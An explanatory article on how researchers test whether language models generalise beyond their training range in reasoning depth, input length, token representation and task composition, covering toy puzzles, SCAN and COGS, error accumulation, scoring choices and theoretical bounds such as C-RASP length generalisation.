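# Testing whether fine-tuned language models generalise to deeper reasoning, longer inputs, new token representations and composed tasks

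## What these tests ask and the terms they use

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Generalisation tests measure whether a model trained on one range of problems can solve problems outside it. Researchers train the model on problems that are short, simple or limited in some other stated way, then change one thing at test time. If accuracy stays high, the model has probably learned a procedure that does not depend on what changed. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may have learned something that works only on problems like the training ones, though the drop can have other causes.

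A toy puzzle makes this concrete. It simplifies one from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), and it has two operations. *Shift* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet (Z becomes A), so CAKE becomes DBLF. *Rotate* moves the first letter to the end, so CAKE becomes AKEC. Suppose a model trains only on four-letter strings, with instructions of one or two operations, in every combination except rotate followed by rotate. Its test problems could then look like this:

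| What differs from training | Test problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the string | shift, rotate: LAMB | BNCM |
| Reasoning depth | shift, rotate, shift: CAKE | CMGE |
| Input length | shift, rotate: NOTEBOOK | PUFCPPLO |
| Token representation | rotate: @#%& | #%&@ |
| Composition | rotate, rotate: CAKE | KECA |

A person who understands the two operations would find none of these rows hard, though NOTEBOOK takes a little more care. For a language model, the rows can differ enormously in difficulty because of how it processes text and how it learned its skills.

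### How a language model gets from text to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. CAKE might become one token, two (CA and KE) or four. The model has a learned list of numbers for each token, called a vector or embedding, and does all further computation on these vectors. If CAKE is a single token, the input does not show its letters, so the model can spell the word only if it learned the spelling elsewhere in training.

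The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most leading models are transformers, in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other positions in the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the layers as turning the data into progressively more abstract features. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections inside the layers, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

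Network depth is the number of layers, which stays fixed however hard the problem is. For a harder problem, the model can instead write more tokens in a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer. For "shift, rotate: CAKE", the chain would be CAKE, DBLF, BLFD. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model only has to carry out one operation at a time. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) presents a theory that treats a chain of thought as the repeated use of one learned step.

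Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on something more specific. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce example responses to prompts. For the toy task, the examples would be thousands of lines pairing an instruction and a string with the correct result, with or without the steps in between. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check rewards those with correct answers. For the toy task, this check would be a few lines of code. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named RLVR and used it as the last training stage, after SFT and a stage of training on preferences between responses.

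Some experimenters train a model from scratch, starting with random weights instead of pretrained ones. These models are small and learn only the task, but the experimenter knows everything they were trained on. A pretrained model may have been trained on internet text that includes rotations of longer strings.

### The four changes

Reasoning depth is the number of steps needed to solve a problem, where each step after the first depends on an earlier one. "Shift, rotate, shift" has depth three, because the rotation works on the result of the first shift and the last shift works on the result of the rotation. Papers also use "depth" for network depth, which is unrelated. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines generalisation in depth as solving problems whose chains of operations are longer than those in training.

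Input length is the number of tokens or items in the problem. NOTEBOOK is twice as long as CAKE, but the reasoning depth is the same because the instruction still has two operations. Length generalisation means correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Papers also differ in what they mean by "length". *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, orders problems by the number of tokens in the worked solution, not by the length of the written problem.

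Token representation means the tokens, and their learned vectors, that stand for the text of a problem. A test can change it in two ways. The first is to use symbols that the model never trained on, such as @#%& in the table. (The table uses rotate for this row because shift has no meaning for symbols without an agreed order.) *To See the Unseen* (2026) does this with small logic problems, replacing one or all of the variable names with unseen symbols. The second is to keep the text the same but split it into different tokens. A tokeniser normally produces one token sequence for a given text, called the canonical tokenisation, but a tester can feed the model another sequence that spells the same text, such as CA and KE where training always had four separate letters.

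Atomic skills are single operations, such as shift and rotate, that a larger task uses as parts. Compositional generalisation means solving a combination of known atomic skills that was absent from training. Shift then rotate gives the same string as rotate then shift, so a model trained on only one order could answer the other correctly while carrying out the wrong steps. Rotate followed by rotate avoids this problem because no training instruction is equivalent to it.

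In practice, the four changes overlap. A three-operation instruction is also a combination that did not appear in training, and it takes more tokens to write. The chain of thought for NOTEBOOK is also longer than the one for CAKE. A low score on a depth test may therefore be partly due to length, unless the experimenter held length constant.

### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot settle the question

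Researchers usually test a trained model on a random share of the examples that they set aside before training. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses a source that differs in some stated way. An in-distribution test can catch a model that has memorised individual answers, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answer on every example from the training source.

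Such rules are easy to find. Suppose a model has learned four facts about "shift, rotate": the first output letter comes one after the second input letter in the alphabet, the second output letter one after the third input letter, the third one after the fourth, and the fourth one after the first. Both these facts and the general procedure give the right answer for all 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so a perfect score on any number of those strings can't show which the model has learned. A longer input such as NOTEBOOK can, because the four facts don't cover a fifth letter.

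Another shortcut a model might use is to store one compound rule per instruction, such as "shift, shift means two letters on". It would then have no rule for an instruction of three operations, or for "rotate, rotate". A model might also learn a way of rotating that works only for the vectors of the 26 letters, in which case it would fail on @#%&.

In *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, Xiao and Liu (2023) proved that whenever the training data leave out some possible inputs to a reasoning step, some function fits all the data but is wrong on every omitted input. Training won't necessarily find such a function, which is why people run experiments.

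Experiments show that trained models differ in ways that held-out examples hide. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, trained transformers on COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas, and varied only how the model scaled its embeddings. All three versions scored 100% on in-distribution examples, but they scored 62%, 78% and 80% on new combinations of familiar words and structures. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, found the same kind of split in reasoning depth, with models that performed alike on problems of three to six steps performing differently on problems of seven to twelve.

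### What a pass and a fail would show

A pass is evidence that the model has a reusable procedure, at least within the range tested. A model that succeeds on eight letters may still fail on eighty. A second shortcut might also solve the test problems, so a pass is stronger evidence when the experimenter has anticipated and blocked possible shortcuts.

A failed test shows only that one model, trained in one way on one dataset, did not produce the right answers, not that this kind of model cannot learn the procedure. For example, the transformer published with the COGS dataset scored 35% on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues reran the original code without early stopping, which ends training once in-distribution performance stops improving, and the score rose to 65%. Further changes to the setup raised it to 81%. More than half of the original gap between 35% and 100% therefore had to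 do with how the experimenters had configured and trained the model.

A model can also have a general procedure and still fail. If it carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will get only about 61% of fifty-step problems right. Fixing this unreliability requires a different remedy from fixing a missing rule. Sometimes the training data also fit more than one rule. No example in the toy training set shows that rotate may follow rotate, so a learner could conclude that it may not without contradicting the data.

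### Where the tests came from

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because human understanding is systematic: anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Thirty years of experiments gave mixed results on whether neural networks can generalise this way. The modern tests start with *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands. A network reads a command such as "jump left" and must output the matching actions, here a left turn and a jump. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

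When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the held-out ones right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In a third experiment, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best score on new commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the correct outputs for many other commands include left turns, which gave the network many examples of how they combine.

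Even this stark failure needs careful interpretation. When the experimenters gave the correct output length to the network that did best on long commands, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so part of the problem was stopping at the wrong point. When they added 32 composed "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 88.4%. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

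Researchers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "compositional". In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) responded by splitting the notion into five properties, each with its own test. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, and productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than those seen in training. Substitutivity means that swapping a word for a synonym leaves the output unchanged. Localism is about whether a model works out the inner parts of an expression before the whole, and overgeneralisation is about whether it applies a rule even to exceptions. They tested models on an artificial language of string operations (such as reverse, repeat and append), similar to the toy task above.

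Their transformer, trained from scratch, scored 92% on ordinary held-out examples. When they withheld four pairs of operations from training, it scored 72% on problems containing those pairs. In their productivity test, which used up to eight operations in training and nine or more in testing, it scored 50%. The 72% surprised them because they had designed the data so that a high ordinary score should already require recombining parts. One explanation they offer is that the network had learned frequent pairs of operations as single units, which works well except on new pairs. The productivity test also changed two things at once. Its test problems were on average about twice as long and twice as deeply nested as the training problems, so the result doesn't show which difference lowered the score.

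These scores are out of date because the networks were small, had no pretraining and wrote no intermediate steps. Researchers still train models on one range, test them on another and test each property separately.

### Why the answer matters in practice

Long worked examples take more work to write and check than short ones, so training problems tend to be short and easy. Any training set has a longest problem, as Xiao and Liu point out, and a model in use can always be given a longer one. If the model learns a procedure from short examples, developers can train it with less effort and still rely on it for long problems. If it learns a shortcut, it will score just as well on short problems but make errors on long ones, where answers take the most work to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release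 do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

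## How a test is built and scored

Most of these tests start with a generator, a program that writes problems with their correct answers and usually the correct steps. A generator for the toy task would have four settings: how many operations the instruction has, how long the string is, which symbols it uses, and which sequences of operations may occur. Because the settings are separate, an experimenter can lengthen the strings without changing anything else.

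To write an arithmetic word problem, the generator in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* first creates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. It then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The same graph can produce either story, so the wording can change without changing the calculation.

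### Splitting the problems

The experimenter then chooses a training range and keeps everything beyond it for testing. In the word-problem study, the training problems had 2 to 10 operations, and the harder test problems fell into two bands, 11 to 14 and 15 to 20. Given 128 attempts, the pretrained model found some correct solutions in the nearer band but almost none in the farther one. Two bands are useful because nearly every model would score close to zero on a single very hard test. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They ran each setup with five random seeds because the random starting weights can affect how well a model generalises.

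Holding out a combination takes more care than holding out a length. If "rotate, rotate" is the test case, "shift, rotate, rotate" has to stay out of the training set too. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) uses sequences of up to three steps, each drawn from twelve arithmetic operations on the numbers 0 to 16. The experimenters checked that no held-out sequence appeared in training. Before training, they fixed the random seeds that determined the split and recorded a digital fingerprint of the split, so nobody could try several splits and keep the one that gave the best results.

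Another method is to change one setting at a time. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a string function and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. They trained it on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six characters and two answers per problem. The first test changed only the functions, using six that the model had not trained on, and accuracy was about 90%. Further tests asked for more answers, used longer outputs, did both, or used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to give more answers, but fell to 6% on the functions that change length. Because the model scored about 90% on the first test, the drop to 6% can't be explained by the model never having learned to work backwards from an output.

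Without such a check, a failure can be uninformative. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on parity (deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), but the models could not fit their training data, so their failure on longer strings is not evidence about length generalisation.

The training data must also give the model a fair chance of working out the rule. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compared a COGS task that models usually solve with one that no current model solves, and argued that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks.

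### Other explanations for a score

Even a careful split leaves other explanations open, such as length, which tends to grow with depth. *COGS* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, acknowledges this about its own nested sentences. The toy task could control for length with a third operation, *keep*, that leaves the string unchanged. "Keep, shift, keep, rotate" is as long as an instruction with four real operations, but only two of its steps change the string. If a model that has learned *keep* fails equally often on both kinds of instruction, length is probably the cause.

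Problems with the same number of operations can differ in depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. If each addition uses the previous total, the depth is seven, but if the numbers are added in pairs, and then the totals in pairs, the depth is three. A generator that counts operations, like the one for the word problems above, would assign both the same difficulty. Tasks of equal depth can also differ a lot in difficulty. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied depth from 5 to 50 steps in three kinds of puzzle. At five steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 98% on tracking variables, 58% on transforming a small grid and 35% on working out alliances among ten agents. In the alliance puzzle, each new tie can change many other relationships, so one step involves much more work.

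A model may also fail a combination because it lacks one of the parts. If it never learned to rotate, its failure on "rotate, rotate" does not show that it cannot compose tasks.

Pretraining can have the opposite effect and make a score too high. In COGS, some words appear in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses them as the object. But pretraining data taken from the internet probably contains a word like "hedgehog" in both roles. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this "combination leakage". An experiment in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) suggests that it raises scores. When the researchers replaced familiar words with ones absent from pretraining, the scores of pretrained models dropped drastically, while those of models without pretraining did not. Some of the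 drop may come from the strangeness of the new words, so it may overstate the effect of leakage.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a search of eight large training corpora for 19 strings from its test, and acknowledges that such checks make earlier exposure less likely but cannot rule it out. Instead of holding out combinations, Xu and colleagues show the model every example, ask it to write a program that produces them, and measure how compactly the program captures the rule.

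Finally, testers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and an answer that runs past the limit counts as wrong. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of answers, and accuracy was 51.55%. A limit of 512 tokens cut off 3.0%, and accuracy was 92.04%. Testers should therefore report how many answers hit the limit.

But hitting the token limit can be a result of failure rather than its cause. In most of the failures that Pang and Wang saw, the model listed possible answers in a loop until it ran out of tokens. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the share of unfinished answers from one small model.

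A dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution for N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as this and other puzzles grew larger. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, an informal comment written largely by an AI model, objected that long solutions could exceed the output limit. It also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study scored models as failing them.

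The researchers responded by dropping the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models already failed at eight disks, which takes 255 moves, and typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit, but suggested that models were cutting their lists of moves short. In a later rerun for *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no output hit the limit, and the researchers concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. The output-limit objection therefore fails for puzzles of moderate size, though the solvability objection was right.

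### How small errors add up

An early wrong move may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then gets a whole chain of T steps right with probability p^T.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until accuracy falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 14 |
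| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | about 693 |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its accuracy over the whole chain falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model complete a chain about ten times as long with the same overall accuracy.

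A drop in accuracy as problems need more steps is weak evidence on its own that a procedure failed to transfer. Suppose a model trained on up to 10 steps solves 90% of 10-step problems. If its error rate per step stays the same, it should solve about 81% of problems at 20 steps and 66% at 40. Scores near those figures would suggest that the model is using the same procedure with the same reliability. A score of 20% at 20 steps would mean that something other than the number of steps had changed.

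The same arithmetic applies to the Tower of Hanoi. At 98% accuracy per move, half of all attempts would contain a mistake by about move 35, and fewer than 1% would get through 255 moves. A first wrong move around move 40 is evidence against the output-limit explanation, but it is roughly what accumulating errors would produce. Accumulating errors don't explain river crossing as easily, because models mostly failed on puzzles that need only 11 moves. A 5% success rate over 11 moves would require an error on about one move in four.

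In the formula p^T, p should be the accuracy of a step when every earlier step is correct. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Averaging over all steps would mix the two rates and make the predicted curve too low. If one mistake already makes the final answer wrong, later mistakes can't lower the score any further. In that case, Chapra and colleagues' argument that p^T is too optimistic because mistakes make further mistakes more likely doesn't hold.

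One way to estimate a model's accuracy on a single step is to give it correct earlier steps and test only the next one. This matches how models usually learn from worked examples. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) explains that each step in training follows correct steps, while normally at test time it follows steps the model generated itself.

Accuracy per step may also change along the chain. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. The best model in their first experiment was nearly perfect on the first word, but its accuracy fell below half within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that the earlier totals were all correct or a chosen share were wrong. Even with correct totals, accuracy at turn 100 was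 below its starting level, so the length of the conversation caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, except in models trained to reason at length before answering.

The formula fits some results well and others badly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variable puzzle, Chapra and colleagues estimated p at 0.987, which predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, close to the measured 55%. On the grid puzzle, their estimate of 0.929 predicts 48% at 10 steps and 3% at 50, but the model scored 25% and 10%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 100% on chains of up to four steps and 0% from five onwards, a drop too sudden for any constant error rate to produce.

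### Choosing a score

The simplest score is exact match on the final answer, the share of answers identical to the correct one. This score also counts answers reached by luck. In the benchmark by Chapra and colleagues, 14.5% of correct answers followed at least one incorrect step, and the figure was 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the alliance puzzle. Exact match on the steps avoids this but can penalise valid steps that the experimenter did not expect. The strictest score requires both the steps and the answer to match, as in the word-problem study. Scoring the two separately shows when they disagree, and Zhao and colleagues found correct steps with wrong answers and the reverse.

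Testers also have to decide how to handle answers that a program can't read. Chapra and colleagues treat unreadable and cut-off answers as missing data, so formatting problems aren't counted as reasoning errors. But long reasoning chains are more likely to hit the output limit, so leaving out cut-off answers could make a model look better at deep reasoning than it is.

Edit distance gives partial credit by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct answer. For "rotate, rotate: CAKE", the correct answer is KECA. The output KECB is one edit away and looks like a random slip. AKEC is two edits away, but it is exactly what a model would produce if it rotated once and stopped. Because edit distance can give a more informative mistake a worse score, it is best used alongside exact match.

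To measure the effect of the change, a tester can calculate retention, which is the out-of-distribution score divided by the in-distribution score. A model that goes from 100% to 60% retains 60%, and one that goes from 50% to 40% retains 80%, although it is worse on both tests. Testers should therefore report the original scores alongside retention. Retention is also misleading when a model can score points by guessing, since a model that has learned nothing still scores 50% on a yes-or-no task. Altabaa and colleagues correct for this with (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 75% on a yes-or-no task then becomes 50%.

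Another option is to report the depth at which failure passes 50%. This reduces the curve to one easily understood number, but that number depends heavily on the threshold. A model with 99% accuracy per step reaches 69 steps at a 50% success rate but only 22 at 80%. Someone who needs reliable answers would care more about the 80% figure.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. Pass@128 therefore measures whether the model can find the solution, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so. When there are few possible answers, success at large k mostly reflects guessing, so it is worth checking the steps too.

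The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of score. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* compared six modelling approaches on 18 tests of compositional generalisation and found that their rankings varied by dataset. A shared source predicted agreement between two datasets better than a shared definition of compositionality did.

### Composed tasks and the compositionality gap

Tests of composition also need to check each step separately. To answer "In what year was the author of this book born?", for example, a model has to know who wrote the book and when that person was born. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on such two-step questions and found that they often failed the full question even when they could answer both parts. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples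 where the model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong, and confirms that newer models have it too.

The parts matter because a model can fail a question by lacking one of the facts, not only by failing to combine them. Suppose a model can recall both facts for 60 of 100 such questions. It answers 45 of those 60 correctly and gets 4 of the other 40 right by luck. Its overall accuracy is 49%, which makes it look bad at combining facts. But 36 of its 51 failures involve a fact it couldn't recall. It failed 15 of the 60 questions for which it could recall both facts, a gap of 25%.

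Comparing average accuracies isn't enough to show whether a model has difficulty combining tasks. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers two independent questions correctly 80% and 70% of the time. Even with no difficulty combining them, it should get both right only 56% of the time. A model may also answer a part correctly by luck, so Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, count a fact as known only if the model gives it consistently across several rewordings.

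### What each kind of study can show

A mathematical proof can cover inputs of every length, which no experiment can. It can show that a certain kind of model cannot perform a task, or that the model could perform it with some setting of its weights. But training may never reach that setting. When Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers with experimental results, predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. A correct prediction of failure can still have the wrong explanation. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity, but the models' failure to fit even the training data points to a problem with training.

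Training a model from scratch shows which solutions training finds. Only in this kind of experiment can the researcher be sure that a held-out case is new to the model and change the training data to see what causes success. However, the models are usually small. The results also depend on how success is defined. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if one run out of many succeeded, which shows that a solution can be learned but not that a typical run will learn it.

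Fine-tuning starts from a model with broad knowledge, so it is closer than training from scratch to how developers build real systems. By fine-tuning copies of the same model on different data, researchers can isolate the effect of that data. They usually can't tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had, because they don't know everything in its pretraining data. Invented tasks reduce this uncertainty, but the pretraining data may have included the underlying operations in another form.

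Tests of released models measure the systems people use, which can have abilities that small models lack. They can show that a model fails at a certain depth or length. But if the training data isn't available, they can't establish whether a model succeeded by generalising, or which part of its training produced the success.

Tests of small trained transformers and tests of released models can give different results on the same task. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could learn to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, even for strings eight times longer than those in training. With written reasoning switched off, none of the five released models they tested solved the task at length 128. The small transformers failed at checking whether a graph contains a particular connection, but at least one released model succeeded.

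## What can be proved about longer and deeper problems

Proofs about generalisation usually establish a bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on test problems, given some facts about its training. A bound is informative only if it is lower than the worst possible error. For the kinds of test described so far, the simplest bound for reasoning models is not lower than that.

### The distance between training and test data

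Zhao and colleagues base their analysis on this inequality:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The loss measures how wrong one output is, on a scale from 0 to B. R_test is the average loss on problems from the test source, and R_train is the average loss on the n training examples. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test sources, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any one event differs between them. δ is the probability of drawing an unlucky set of training examples for which the inequality fails.

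Suppose every training string has four letters and every test string has eight. The event "the string has four letters" has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing, so Δ is 1, its largest possible value. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A more careful argument reduces the middle term to BΔ, but the limit is still at least B, and every model satisfies it because no loss can exceed B. The same is true of any test made up entirely of depths, symbols or combinations that never occurred in training.

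The distance also doesn't reflect how the problems are related. Eight-letter strings that need the same two operations are as far from the training data as random symbols. A rising upper limit on the error doesn't show that the error itself rises. So although Zhao and colleagues treat the inequality as a foundation for their view that chain-of-thought reasoning works only near the training data, the evidence for that view comes from their experiments, in which models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters.

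The last term has a separate problem, because the proof does not cover a model trained on the examples in the formula. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent measurements is likely to be from its true value. This works for a finished model scored on fresh examples, but training fits the model to the same examples used to measure its loss. For example, a lookup table could store the answers for 10,000 random four-letter strings and be wrong on all other strings. Its training loss would be zero. With δ at 0.05 and test strings from the same source, the inequality would limit its average loss to about 1% of B, yet the table would be wrong on about 98% of all four-letter strings.

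Zhao and colleagues also derive an exponential fall in accuracy as a problem includes more unfamiliar symbols, operations and combinations, but this follows directly from their assumption that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. For length, they propose that error is lowest at the training length and rises towards 100% on both sides, like an upside-down bell curve. They describe this curve as a modelling choice, with its width fitted to data.

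### Adding up the risk of each step

Liang and colleagues get further by dividing a problem into T steps. At each step the model reads the current state, which must contain everything the next step needs, and writes k tokens. Training supplies n examples of each step, but no complete solution. If R_i is the average loss on step i when the model starts from a correct state, then

R_final ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T)

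The factor in front depends on the largest possible loss and the number of tokens per step, but not on the number of steps.

The proof assumes that the model always picks the most probable token. Until the first mistake, the model's chain is identical to the correct one, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step i is no higher than the error rate on that step alone. When the model picks a wrong token, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is therefore at least ln 2, and the average loss over the step is at least ln 2 / k, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate. The proof assumes the full loss B after a mistake.

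This bound is close to the p^T calculation but doesn't require errors to be independent. If each step fails 1% of the time, adding the rates gives at most 10% failure over ten steps, compared with 9.6% from 1 − 0.99^10. Over a hundred steps it gives 100%, compared with 63%. The bound is informative only while the summed losses stay below ln 2 / k. For twenty steps of ten tokens each, this requires the model to give the right token a probability of about 99.7%.

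This growth with T is unavoidable in general, because Liang and colleagues construct a task in which any mistake carries through to the final answer. If the risks of the individual steps sum to at most 1, the final risk in this task is at least half that sum.

An experimenter has to estimate the step risks from examples, and using one predictor for every step reduces the total estimation error. With a separate predictor for each of the T steps and n examples per step, each estimate would be off by order 1/√n, and the total by order T/√n. A shared predictor learns from all nT examples, which lowers the total error to order √(T/n). Going from 4 steps to 16 then doubles the error instead of quadrupling it. This comparison holds the number of examples per step constant, so the longer task comes with more data. If the total number of examples is fixed, the shared predictor's error is again proportional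 to T.

Liang and colleagues also show that √(T/n) is the best possible rate for a learner that picks the rule with the lowest training loss. In their construction, two candidate rules differ so little at each step that the learner often picks the wrong one, and the small added loss at each step accumulates over the chain. The bound's numerical value is of little use, though, because for a transformer it grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. For a language model of ordinary size, it would far exceed the largest possible loss.

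The theorem's main assumption is that the training examples for each step come from the same distribution as the states on the correct path through the target problem, so only the combination of steps may be new. If the distributions differ, each step adds a term to the sum, equal to the largest difference between the risk on the training states and the risk on the target states over all the models the learner could choose. If nothing else limits this term, it can be as large as B times the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the difficulty with Zhao and colleagues' bound can return at every step.

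In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the state includes a list of the operations still to be done. The three-step chains used for fine-tuning never include a list of nine operations, so the distance at the first step is 1. The models still solved 79% of nine-step problems, which the bound doesn't explain.

Xiao and Liu ask for more and get a stronger result. They give three conditions that together are sufficient for solving problems of any length:

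- A single step has a finite number of possible inputs, all of which occur in training.
- The model solves the problem by applying the step repeatedly and writing down each result.
- The elements needed for the next step always lie within some fixed distance of one another in the text.

In 2 + 3 × 4, the next step is 3 × 4, whose elements are at most two positions apart. Ordinary addition breaks the third condition. When two n-digit numbers are written on one line with a plus sign between them, their last digits are n + 1 positions apart. Arranging the digits differently can fix this. In the toy task, rotating a whole string in one step breaks the first condition because the string can have any length, whereas copying one letter has only 26 possible inputs.

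When the training data cover every possible input to a reasoning step, any function that fits the data perfectly is correct at every step, so no errors accumulate. But few reasoning steps in ordinary language have a small enough set of possible inputs for training data to cover them all.

### Tasks with a short program

A transformer that does not write out intermediate steps has to compute the answer in one pass through its layers. The questions are then whether a single transformer of fixed size can solve the task at every length, and whether training would produce such a transformer.

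RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate what a transformer's layers can do. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on a task if and only if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2025 using another variant, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. It can then add up counts and compare the results.

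Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, fits C-RASP well. The program counts the ones, counts the zeros and compares the two numbers, and the same program works for strings of any length. Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, does not fit because C-RASP has no operation that tests for oddness. A program would have to check whether the number of ones is 1, 3, 5 and so on, and this list grows with the length of the string.

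Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal learner that always picks the simplest transformer fitting every string up to some length. If C-RASP can express the task, this learner finds a solution that works at all lengths once the training strings are long enough, though the theorem does not give the length required.

### How long the training strings must be

Earlier work found limits on the required length for one-layer programs and some restricted two-layer programs. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute such a limit for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two layers.

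The argument considers two programs that agree on every string shorter than N but disagree on some string of length N. A learner that has seen only strings shorter than N cannot tell which program is the target. The required training length is therefore the largest N for any pair of programs of a given size. An algorithm that computed an upper limit on this length could also be used to decide whether a program accepts any string at all, by checking every string up to that limit. But a two-layer program can encode a polynomial equation, using the counts of different symbols as the unknowns, so that it accepts some string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no algorithm can compute the limit either.

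This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and many tasks are still easy. Majority, for example, has a one-layer program, so the earlier limits apply to it. Under the theorem's very strict standard for success, a model that works on inputs up to a million tokens but fails on longer ones counts as a failure.

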